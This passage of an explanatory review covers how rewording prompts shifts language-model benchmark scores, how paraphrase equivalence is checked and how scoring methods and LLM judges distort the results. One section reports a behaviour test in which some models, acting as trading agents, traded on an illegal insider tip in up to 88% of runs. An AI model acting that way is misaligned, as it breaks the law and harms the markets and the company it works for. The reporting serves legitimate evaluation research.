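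Researchers have offered several explanations for the gap between "forbid" and "allow" questions. Rugg, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent. In *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz trace the effect to indifferent people, based on four experiments with 1,008 German adults. People who don't care either way are reluctant to say that something should be forbidden and equally reluctant to say that it should be allowed, so they answer "no" to both questions. Bregje Holleman's ten experiments in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) support a related account: the two questions measure the same attitudes, but people translate those attitudes into "yes" and "no" differently. She found that the extreme sound of "yes, forbid" explains only part of the gap, and that the less definite meanings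 of answers to "allow" questions also contribute.

Rewording has more room to change answers to opinion questions than to benchmark items, because opinion questions have no correct answer and many people have no firm view. But rewording the instructions for a task can also shift people's answers. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave paid annotators and five language models the same reworded instructions for labelling short texts. In an emotion-labelling task, replacing the emotion names with synonyms changed people's answers significantly, and so did adding "Be careful with your answer". Changing a conjunction in the list of labels made no significant difference. The tasks were subjective, and Li and colleagues call for the same experiment on objective tasks.

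People's reactions to a change in wording aren't a safe guide to how a model will react. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families on 2,578 pairs of survey questions, 40 of which compared "allow" with "forbid". No model followed the human pattern on all five of the wording and layout effects studied, and every model changed its answers significantly after some kinds of typo that don't affect people.

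### Equal difficulty

Two phrases can mean the same thing to everyone and still differ in how hard they are to follow. The eight-word instructions in the first table come from WISE, a test suite by Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026). In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, they found that models can comply with one version of such an instruction far more often than another, even when people agree unanimously on what it requires.

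The difficulty of two wordings has to be judged without using the model's own scores, for instance by how quickly and accurately people follow each version. If the wordings had to be equally difficult for the model before its scores on them could be compared, any pair that produced different scores would be ruled out, and no model could ever be found sensitive to wording.

"Closer in Levenshtein distance" and "closer in spelling" are unequal by that test. Most educated adults can judge which word is closer in spelling but have never met the term "Levenshtein distance". This is fine, and even necessary, for CUTE's purpose. The easier phrase only needs to have the same answer key on the items in the test. To measure the spread across ordinary phrasings, the alternatives should also have the same truth conditions and people should read them alike. Otherwise, the spread mixes the effect of wording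 with the effect of changing the task.

### Checking equivalence with a program or with people

For some tasks, a program can replace human judgment of the phrases. An evaluator with a list of spelling items can compute the correct answer to each one under several definitions of distance and remove the items whose answer depends on the definition. This takes a few lines of code and would catch "cat: cup or cattle?". It covers only the definitions the evaluator thought of, and it works only where a program can calculate the answer.

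Elsewhere, researchers usually show people pairs of phrasings. Faghih and colleagues had five annotators judge, yes or no, whether the questions in each of 1,072 reworded pairs "ask the exact same thing". All the pairs had already passed the researchers' automatic filter, and the annotators agreed with it on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark. The remaining pairs, about 28 in all, should be rewordings that a person rejected. On TruthfulQA these were 2% of pairs, too few to explain why rewording changed so many more of Qwen-3 8B's answers than repetition did.

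The percentages measure how often people agreed with the filter. They don't show whether two people would agree with each other or how many sound rewordings the filter threw away.

The criterion given to annotators also matters. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students reviewed each of 500 pairs and accepted a paraphrase only if it kept every key entity, relation and condition of the original question. This is close to a test of truth conditions and stricter than asking whether two questions seem the same overall.

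Rating on a scale can also reveal doubts that a yes-or-no question hides. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a language model to write four paraphrases of the instructions given to an LLM judge, a model that marks other models' answers. The average pair scored 0.93 on a standard measure of sentence similarity, above the usual threshold of 0.80. Three human annotators then rated whether the prompts required the same task, and the average was only 76 out of 100. The paper describes this as highly equivalent, but it could equally mean that some pairs were not quite the same task. The similarity measure is poor evidence here, because such scores tend to be high for sentences that share a topic and most of their words, even if one word reverses the meaning.

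Adding annotators won't fix some errors in judging whether two wordings ask for the same thing. An annotator who doesn't know what Levenshtein distance is can't judge whether it matches "closer in spelling". One who does know may think of an easy case like "happy" and approve the swap without considering a harder one like "cattle". Showing annotators a sample of the real items, including the least clear ones, alongside the phrases would help with the second problem.

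### Checking equivalence with language models

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use an LLM to check whether two wordings ask for the same thing. The LLM's agreement with people tends to be high, but that can hide bad rewordings that it approved. In *Brittlebench* (2026), an LLM judge checked whether 2,400 altered benchmark questions kept the information needed to answer them, and it found five that didn't. On a smaller sample, it agreed with human experts 94% of the time. If it was as lenient on that sample, nearly all the disagreements were questions that it approved and people rejected. People would then have rejected roughly 6% of the sample, about thirty times the judge's own failure rate of 0.2%.

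Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured this problem on pairs of sentences, one supposed to be grammatical and the other not. Validators had to pick the better sentence. In an English set of 348 pairs, native speakers did not support the official answer on 19. Recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, which was about the same as a panel of five people or slightly better. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the bad pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%. A validator that approved all 348 pairs would have agreed with the human majority on 94.5%.

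When most items are sound, high agreement is weak evidence that a validator can catch bad ones. Measuring the share it catches requires a set that contains known bad items. For paraphrases, an evaluator could plant some rewordings that change the task and count how many the validator accepts.

Planted rewordings should share most of their words with the original, because models seem to miss changes in meaning when the wording stays similar. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) took moral scenarios that people and models had rated almost identically and altered a few words so that the meaning changed substantially. People adjusted their ratings, but the models tended to give nearly the same rating as before, according to the summary in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025). A validator with this weakness would approve a paraphrase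 in which one small substitution had changed the question.

Adding judges makes the filter stricter. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) combined LLM judges with five human annotators and a model trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another. It repeated the analysis on only the paraphrases that every LLM judge accepted, and the tested models were still inconsistent. This is good evidence that bad paraphrases weren't causing the inconsistency.

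Strict filters can also remove sound items, since LLM validators reject some of them, and not at random. Among pairs whose official answer people supported, Tang and Qu found that ten small open models scored 18.9 points lower on those the main LLM validator had flagged than on those it had accepted. The models also scored lower on pairs flagged by a single human judge, but by 13.7 points. Deleting all the pairs the LLM flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. A repeat on Dutch sentences, with the method fixed in advance, gave a similar gap of 13.4 points.

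Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with paraphrases, and grammar judgments are a different task, but the mechanism would easily apply to them. If an LLM validator tends to reject valid phrasings that other models also handle poorly, the remaining phrasings will be the ones models handle well, and a wording check built on them will understate how much scores depend on wording.

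## How far do scores move when only the wording changes?

Two early studies found that scores can move a long way even when a prompt's meaning stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words the same and varied only formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a mid-sized Meta model, moved by up to 76 points, and how well a format worked for one model was a poor guide to how well it worked for another. Mizrahi and colleagues then reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and ran them on 20 models. On a task about homophones, words that sound alike, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best of four OpenAI models under one instruction and the worst under another that asked for the same thing.

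To see how much wording changes the order of models, they calculated Kendall's W for each task. It is 1 when every wording ranks the models identically and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Only two of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases scored above 0.85. The ten lowest values, from 0.27 to 0.54, all belonged to the LMENTRY tasks, which include writing a word that lacks a given letter and picking the word with more letters. Some of that reordering may be noise, because they tested each wording on only 100 items and deliberately picked the LMENTRY tasks on which models scored lowest, where small differences are enough to reorder the models.

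Studies since then have reported figures from 0.1 to 75 points. The figures vary partly because the researchers reworded different things and partly because they used different methods to reduce many scores to one number.

### Asking for exactly eight words

WISE (October 2026), a test suite by Zhan and colleagues, isolates the instruction's wording better than most test suites. It has 100 short factual requests, each with a target length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counts the words in the whole reply, so nobody has to judge correctness. The team sent every request to thirteen models from seven companies, three times per wording, and changed only the sentence that states the length.

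Two Google Gemini models replied in about three words whatever the target. Zhan and colleagues couldn't rule out a fault in how their software extracted the replies, so they left both models out of the main results. The other eleven models complied as follows.

| Instruction | Replies of the right length (%) | Change from the plain form (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words (plain form) | 49.5 | – |
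| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1 | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9 | −2.6 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8 | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0 | −10.4 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9 | −20.5 |

The changes in the second and third rows are small enough to be chance, but the other three are not. When the team reran two of the forms in a later experiment, the plain form scored 49.2% and "Avoid using any number of words other than N" scored 27.9%, so rerunning the same wording changed each average by a point or less.

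The misses also got bigger. Replies were off by an average of 0.7 words under the plain form and 3.0 under the worst form. Some misses were tiny. Asked for five words in the plain form, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet." Under the "avoid using" form, it added "here" to the end, which made the reply one word too long.

Negative wording may not be the only cause of the lower scores, since "Do not fail to answer" is a double negative and did no harm. Zhan and colleagues therefore tested two more positive phrasings on nine of the models, which scored 54.9% with the plain one. They scored 48.2% with the longer "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words". With "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which puts the number last, they scored 36.7%, not much better than the 33.8% for "avoid using". In a further experiment, four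 more phrasings about avoiding or excluding other lengths all scored below the plain one. Zhan and colleagues conclude that several features matter together, including length, the position of the number and negation.

Across the three experiments there are twelve forms, and the phrase around the number sorts them better than negation does.

| What the form contains | Number of forms | Change from the plain form (points) |
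|---|---|---|
| "exactly N words" | 3, besides the plain form | +0.7 to −6.7 |
| "N words" without "exactly" | 4 | −8.6 to −15.2 |
| N, without "words" after it | 4 | −18.2 to −30.5 |

The groups don't overlap. This pattern comes from looking back at only eleven comparisons, so it would need a test on new forms. One possible reason is that "exactly eight words" appears far more often in training data than "no word count except eight". If so, models do worse with unusual phrases even when the meaning is plain to a person. "Levenshtein distance" is an unusual phrase too, so the swap in CUTE was sensible to try.

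### Different models stumble on different forms

An average over eleven models hides large differences between them. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 54.7% of the time with the plain form and 4.7% with "avoid using". The same change lowered Claude Opus 4.8's compliance only from 82.3% to 79.0%, but "Use no word count except N" lowered it from 80.7% to 24.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied more often with "Never use more or fewer than N words" than with the plain form, at 67.0% against 58.3%.

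These differences change how the models rank. "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs compared with the plain form, moving Opus from first to fifth and Sonnet into first. Other wordings changed the ranking less. "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" reversed 7.4% of pairs, and "avoid using" left the top three unchanged, though Haiku dropped from sixth to last.

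People had no such trouble understanding the instructions. Five annotators each read the plain form and five avoidance and exclusion forms, at all four target lengths, and judged whether the instruction required exactly N words. They all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" did, yet models complied with it 12.2 points less often than with the plain form. For "Use no word count except N", the annotators said yes in 18 of 20 judgments, while models complied 30.5 points less often than with the plain form. The annotators didn't have to write answers that followed the instructions, though, so people might also find some forms harder to follow.

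The effect extends to other requirements, but unevenly. When asked to use a given keyword exactly once, six models complied 77.4% of the time with a positive instruction, 55.3% with a prohibition and 44.3% with an "avoid" form. The drop came mostly from replies that left the keyword out. When the requirement was a length of 8 to 12 words, compliance was 89.4%, 85.8% and 80.6%, in the same order. For replies in JSON, a strict data format, "avoid" had the highest compliance, at 20.6% against 13.1% for the positive form. That reversal was due to GPT-4o mini, which went from 7% with the positive form to 55% with "avoid". DeepSeek Chat got worse, and the other four models never rose above 6%.

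WISE is a hard test for a language model. The team capped replies at 120 tokens and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, which left little room to draft an answer, count its words and revise it. Models that reason at length before answering might follow all twelve forms equally well.

### Adding phrases around the instruction

Many prompt writers add a persona ("you are an experienced lawyer") or a "please". Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested such additions on decision models, which read a text and estimate how likely each answer on a given list is to be correct. Companies use these models to route support tickets or flag messages.

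The main test used five persona lines and five polite openings on 600 items from each of four datasets. Personas lowered the accuracy of Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, by an average of 0.3 points, and politeness lowered it by 0.1. Bodner had set 2 points in advance as the smallest change a team would act on, and the data ruled out an average effect that large in either direction. A line in capitals telling the model to think carefully changed accuracy by about a quarter of a point. For four of the six models from other vendors that completed the test, the data also ruled out an average effect of 2 points. Politeness lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's decision model by 1.4 points.

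These effects are negligible compared with the 20 to 30 points in WISE. The two results are compatible because Bodner's additions leave the original instruction in place and change neither the right answer nor how to find it, while Zhan and colleagues replaced the sentence that states the task. Bodner also cites a case in which rewording the rule for ticket priority changed Jev's accuracy by 24 points.

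Removing information from the prompt also had large effects. In one of Bodner's datasets, the options were 24 invented software tools with names such as "Mossgate Queue". Jev's accuracy fell to 5.8% when the options showed only the invented brand, "Mossgate". Adding a one-line description of each tool raised accuracy 25 points above its level with the full names. A rewording that drops a helpful word can therefore lower the score by removing information, which can look like sensitivity to wording.

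The kind of task probably matters too. In a multiple-choice test, the item contains the question and the options, so the instruction adds little beyond "pick one and reply with its number". A model has less to get wrong in following that instruction than in following one that sets an exact length.

### Rewording the questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, kept that sort of instruction fixed and reworded the questions. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and 34 models answered the original and all five paraphrases. They also report trying other versions of the instruction and seeing no change in the answers, but they did not test this systematically.

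On average, a model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions when their wording changed, depending on the benchmark. Most scores fell. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical mix of paraphrases, and one scored lower. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a Kendall's τ above 0.9 between the old and new rankings on every benchmark.

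This seems to contradict what Mizrahi and colleagues found, but rankings should be steadier here for two reasons. The effects of rewording separate questions tend to cancel out, while those of a new instruction can add up. The models' average scores also ranged from 24% to 87%, and a shift of a few points can't reorder models that are twenty points apart.

Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models were trained on the original questions, which would make the original wording easier for them. Slightly more models lost points on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the trend wasn't statistically significant. The team hadn't checked the paraphrases by hand, so bad ones could also explain part of the drop.

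### Typos do more harm than paraphrases

*Brittlebench*, a paper by Meta researchers, compares paraphrases with other kinds of change. In the October 2026 version, GPT-4o rewrote each question once with different words, once with different sentence structure, and once freely. The other changes included typos, split or merged words, extra spaces, and stray quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. The table gives results for some of the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

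| Model | Drop under paraphrase (points) | Drop under typos and other word-level changes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 5.66 | 9.32 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 7.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 9.42 |

"Drop" here means the fall from the original score to the lowest score in that group of changes, averaged over the six benchmarks. Even by this worst-case measure, paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by less than a point. The synonym swaps on MMLU, which also replaced technical names, lowered scores far more.

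The researchers offer two explanations for the small drops. Models may be robust to paraphrase, or paraphrases written by a language model may be easier to read than the original questions because they use the standard prose that models handle best. If the second explanation is right, automatic paraphrases understate how much scores depend on wording, since people's own phrasings are messier.

GPT-5 is the exception, and it ran with minimal reasoning. But reasoning may not help much. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step on questions with typos, missing small words or extra spaces, its average loss shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

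The same data allow a second calculation, which splits the variation in a model's results into a part due to the items and a part due to the prompt. Each answer counts as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Some items are easy for the model and others hard, so results vary between items. If an item is right under some versions and wrong under others, results also vary within that item. The two parts add up to the total:

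total variance = variance between the items' average scores + average variance within an item

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in ten versions. It gets 70 right in every version, 10 wrong in every version, and the other 20 right in half of the versions. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Scores on the first two groups don't vary between versions. Each of the other 20 questions has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.05 over all 100. The prompt's share of the total variance is 0.05 ÷ 0.16, or 31%.

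In the real data, this share was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. It covers all the alterations, including typos and stray quotation marks, so it overstates the effect of ordinary rephrasing. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so the share includes changes in answers that would have occurred even if the same prompt had been repeated. For that reason, they call the figure an upper bound.

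The share can also mislead when a model makes few errors, because it can be high even if scores move little. If a model gets 98 of 100 questions right in every version and the other two right half the time, the prompt's share is about 51%, though the model's results change on only two questions.

### The 74.7-point gap

The largest figure comes from BenchDrift (August 2026), software by Thakur and colleagues that tests how many phrasings of a question a model can handle. One language model rewrites each problem, a second discards any rewrite whose answer has changed, and a third grades the replies. The team tested eight open models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths), MMLU and MATH-Hard (harder maths). About 20 rewrites per problem passed the filter, with a range of 3 to 92.

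From the replies they calculated three scores:

- reported accuracy, the share of problems the model solves in the original wording
- worst-case accuracy, the share it solves in the original wording and in every rewrite
- best-case accuracy, the share it solves in at least one version

Microsoft's Phi-4 had a reported accuracy of 93.4% on GSM8K, with a worst case of 38.2% and a best case of 99.2%. Averaged over all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, reported accuracy was 59.4%, the worst case was 13.5% and the best case was 88.2%, a gap of 74.7 points between worst and best.

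Some kinds of rewrite did far more harm than others. Adding extra whitespace made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, while splitting the problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. Restating the problem as a small program made 41.2% of correct answers wrong but also corrected 21.6% of wrong ones. These rewrites count as "the same question in other words" only under a loose definition, because the filter required only that the problem's answer stay the same, and a rewrite can change the problem without changing its answer.

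Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked the filter or the marking, but they repeated the analysis with other language models in the three roles. In one repeat, the share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one rewrite fell from 45.9% to 34.0%, so about a quarter of the measured losses depended on which models did the checking. The ranking of models by fragility stayed almost the same.

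On GSM8K, the better models kept a larger share of their correct answers across all the rewrites. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B kept about 40%, and Mistral-7B kept about 6%. The paper concludes instead that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because these models lose many more correct answers than they gain. But as with the synonym swaps, a model with a high score has more correct answers to lose.

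### Why the figures differ so much

The studies answer different questions about the same kind of data.

| Study | What changed | Headline figure (points) | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodner | Phrases around the instruction | 0.1 to 0.3 | Average change over several added phrases |
| *Brittlebench* | The questions | 0.38 and 5.66 | Original score minus the lowest of three paraphrased scores |
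| Zhan and colleagues | The instruction | 20.5 | Score under one wording minus score under another |
| Thakur and colleagues | The questions | 74.7 | Items right in at least one version minus items right in all |

The mean shift is the average score over all the rewordings minus the original score. The range is the highest score under any wording minus the lowest. Both use only the overall score for each wording, whereas worst-case accuracy counts an item as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every wording.

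The worst case can fall sharply even when the mean shift and the range are both zero. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 items right under the original wording. Under each rewording, it misses a random 30 of those 600 (5%) and gets 30 of the other 400 right. It then scores 60% under every wording.

Now count the items that are right every time. After one rewording, 95% of the original 600 survive. If the second rewording breaks its own random 5%, independently of the first, then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, survive both. After 20 rewordings the surviving share is

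0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so only about 215 of the 600 items are right under all the wordings. The best case grows in the same way, because each rewording gives the 400 wrong items another chance.

| Rewordings | Score under each wording (%) | Right under every wording (%) | Right under at least one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57.0 | 63.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 46.4 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 60 | 35.9 | 81.7 |
| 20 | 60 | 21.5 | 91.6 |

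With 20 rewordings per problem, a model whose score is the same under every wording still has a gap of 70 points. BenchDrift's averages (13.5%, 59.4% and 88.2%) are similar to those in the last row. A reader can learn little from a gap of that size about how far the score would move if the benchmark had used another wording. The gap would have been smaller if the team had written five rewrites per problem instead of 20.

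Real flips are not independent, because some items are more fragile than others. In BenchDrift's analysis of how many rewrites an evaluator needs, 67.2% of problems flipped at least once across all their rewrites. One randomly chosen rewrite flipped 30% of those problems, five flipped 74%, and ten flipped 93%. As shares of all problems, these are about 20%, 50% and 62%. If each rewrite flipped a fresh random 20% of all problems, five would flip 67% and ten would flip 89%. Because the same fragile problems keep flipping, the worst-case score still falls as rewrites are added, but more slowly than it would if flips were independent.

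Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, studied the source of these flips. Across four models, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between phrasing and example. A phrasing was rarely the best or the worst on every example. This is close to the flat-line case above, where each wording helps some items and hurts others and the effects cancel in the total. The instructions in WISE behave differently. "Use no word count except N" hurt much more often than it helped, so the average fell.

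Worst-case and best-case figures also reflect random variation unrelated to wording. If each of a model's correct answers had a 1% chance of turning wrong every time an evaluator repeated the prompt word for word, only 82% would stay correct through 20 repeats. Thakur and colleagues reduced this problem by using temperature zero, but they asked each version only once. Guessing inflates the best case. A model that guessed afresh on 21 versions of a four-option question would answer correctly at least once 99.8% of the time. It would almost never be right on all 21, so the gap between its best and worst case would be close to 100 points.

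To judge whether a published score would have been different under another wording, a reader needs the mean shift and the range, which tends to widen as the evaluator adds wordings. Worst-case accuracy suits settings where a single failure does harm, such as a safety filter that an attacker can keep testing with new phrasings until one gets through. An evaluator who reports worst-case accuracy should state how many phrasings it covers, because the figure means little otherwise.

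### Behaviour tests without an answer key

Some evaluations measure what a model chooses to do, such as whether it will break the law under pressure, rather than whether its answers are correct. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* describes such a test by Aithos, a foundation that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions. In the scenario, a model works as a trading agent for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger. Aithos wrote 36 versions of the story and ran each one 300 times on seven models. Three models never traded on the tip in some versions but did so in 70% to 88% of runs in others. Llama 3.3 70B acted on the tip in 43% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs per version, that 45-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

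Some of the rewrites may have changed more than the wording, though. In the original story, a colleague passes on the tip with the words "you know the deal" before warning that management would be unhappy if anyone found out, which can sound like tacit encouragement. At least one full rewrite dropped the phrase and kept the warning. Aithos raises the possibility that the original contained subtle cues of this sort, since the four models that broke the law did so more often in the original than in the rewrites on average. Without an answer key, an evaluator can't use a program to confirm that two versions pose the same choice. The GPT and Claude models refused every time, so these results don't show how wording would affect them in a scenario with a stronger temptation.

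## How much of that movement comes from the scoring?

Rewording a prompt can change the form of a reply without changing whether it is right. If the scoring method recognises only one form, the score drops and the model looks sensitive to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?*, the study with 12 prompt templates, attributes much of the sensitivity reported in earlier research to this scoring problem.

### Three ways to mark an answer

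A scorer can mark a multiple-choice question using the model's token probabilities, without reading a reply. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The scorer looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. This method suits models that have only learned to continue text and can't reliably follow an instruction to pick a letter.

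Chat models often begin their replies with something other than the answer letter. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told four chat models to reply with a single letter, but Google's Gemma 7B usually began by repeating "Answer:". Its most probable letter differed from the choice in its written reply on 56.8% of questions. On the exam benchmark MMLU, it scored 30.2% by letter probabilities and 50.8% by its written replies. Mistral 7B usually started with the letter, and it scored 53.2% and 53.6% by the same two methods.

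Pattern matching does use the written reply. A program searches it for a fixed form, such as whatever follows "Final answer:", and compares the result with the key. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested this on 36 open models and 15 benchmarks. Llama 3 70B departed from the requested format on over 60% of free-form maths problems, which lowered its score by 29 points. Gemma 3 27B nearly always used the right format on reading-comprehension questions, but lost 28.7 points because its answers didn't match the key's wording closely enough.

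The third method gives the question, the key and the reply to an LLM judge, which decides whether the reply matches the key. The judge can accept "fifty years" when the key is "50 years".

None of these methods always gives the highest score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports that on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test, Gemma 4 scored 45.7% by pattern matching and 86.6% by letter probabilities, while Qwen 3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%.

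### A right answer in the wrong form

Suppose a question asks which word is closest in spelling to "happy" and offers A) glad, B) apply, C) merry and D) content. The table shows how a model that knows the answer might reply under three of the templates in *Flaw or Artifact?*. The pattern matcher looks for the letter B after "Answer:".

| What the prompt requests | Model's reply | Pattern matcher | LLM judge |
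|---|---|---|---|
| The form "Answer: [choice]" | Answer: B | right | right |
| The form "I have chosen option [choice]" | I have chosen option B | wrong | right |
| Nothing specific; options numbered 1 to 4 | 2 | wrong | right |

The model picks "apply" every time and follows every instruction. Over a thousand such items, the pattern matcher would score the model at 100% under the first template and 0% under the other two.

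Scoring by letter probabilities is also unreliable with the second template. The model is about to write "I", so all four letters have tiny probabilities, and "A" may score highest because it is also an English word. A careful evaluator would adapt the scoring to each template, but that is easy to forget when a program generates dozens of them.

### Replacing the rigid scorer with a judge

*Flaw or Artifact?* tested seven models on six benchmarks. Four models were open (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three were commercial (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o wrote the prompt templates, 12 for the multiple-choice tests and 12 for each of the three open-ended benchmarks. The paper scored the results with a rigid method and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. On the multiple-choice tests, the rigid method was letter probabilities, applied only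 to the open models.

The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When scored by letter probabilities, Gemma 2 got from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge marked the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

The study's text also gives Gemma 2 a range of 0.17 across templates under the judge, which can't be right. If the highest and lowest of 12 scores are 0.17 apart, the standard deviation is smallest when the other ten lie exactly halfway between them. Even then it is

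0.17 ÷ √24 ≈ 0.035

which is seven times the reported value. The table of results gives a standard deviation of 0.0046, and that limits the range to about 0.02. The text may have a misplaced decimal point, since a range of 0.017 would fit.

The models' ranking also became more consistent across templates. The team measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over all pairs of templates. The correlation is 1 when two templates rank the models identically and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

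| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rigid scorer | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | Llama 3.1 and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Even with the judge, the four open models often changed places on GPQA Diamond. Agreement between the templates' rankings is 0.90 when all seven models are included, probably because the commercial models are too far ahead for any template to rank an open model above them.

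On MATH, a rule-based scorer can do as well as a judge. The scorer simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether two of them are equivalent, so it accepts a right answer in several forms. But the MATH templates are a mild test of wording, because they mostly swap labels such as "Problem:" and "Task:", or "Answer:" and "Solution:", and use different worked examples.

The same pattern appeared in two older models. The standard deviation for Llama 2 7B fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average score rose from 37.1% to 55.9%. The higher average suggests that the rigid method had been missing many right answers.

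### How much sensitivity remains

The paper concludes that wording sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Its human check supports this for overall scores but not for individual questions.

Three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates. On 73% of questions, the model was right under every template or wrong under every template. The paper takes this as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But on the other 27%, or 80 of the 300 questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The share was 48% on GPQA Diamond and 32% on MATH, where the overall scores barely moved, so the gains and losses must have mostly cancelled out. People marked these replies, so a rigid scorer can't have caused the changes.

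Some of the 80 changes may be ordinary run-to-run variation, because the study reports no repeat runs of a single template.

*Look at the Text* also found that better scoring removes only part of the variation. The team introduced typos into questions and measured the entropy of each model's answers, which is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it splits evenly between two options. For Gemma 7B, entropy was 0.60 when measured from letter probabilities and 0.40 from written replies. For Mistral 7B, whose letter probabilities and replies usually agreed, the figures were 0.32 and 0.34.

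Evidence from other studies is mixed. *PlotPick* (2026), which tests how well models read numbers off scientific charts, first reported that a more detailed prompt raised scores by 1 to 3 points. After the team corrected a fault in the scoring, the detailed prompt scored 0.5 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 lower for Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

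But the large effects in WISE, which tests exact word counts, can't come from a scorer misreading the form of an answer, because a program counts the words. In BenchDrift, the judge accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer, and many answers still flipped.

The two sides of the dispute also tested different kinds of wording. The templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* give the same simple instruction, such as choosing an option, and the SimpleQA templates add only a decorative phrase such as "Channel your inner detective". The WISE team reworded the task itself. Scoring therefore seems to explain most of the movement in overall scores when the instruction adds little to the question and the evaluator uses letter probabilities, but much less when the instruction sets the task.

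Newer models may also be less sensitive to wording, however their answers are scored. *CombEval* (2026) gave models counting problems in a fixed template and in a natural-language rewrite that a solver had verified. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash got significantly fewer problems right in both forms than in either form alone. For GPT-5.5, the drop was only 0.76%.

### Judges make mistakes too

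An LLM judge replaces one source of error with another, and a lenient judge can hide real sensitivity. If a share *a* of a model's replies is right, the score the judge reports is

score = *a* × (share of right replies it accepts) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong replies it accepts)

If a judge's error rates are the same under two wordings, the measured difference between their scores shrinks to the true difference multiplied by the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for valid and invalid replies. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), most judges accepted more than 96% of valid replies but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. With a judge that accepts 96% of valid replies and 75% of invalid ones, a true 20-point difference would appear as about 4 points.

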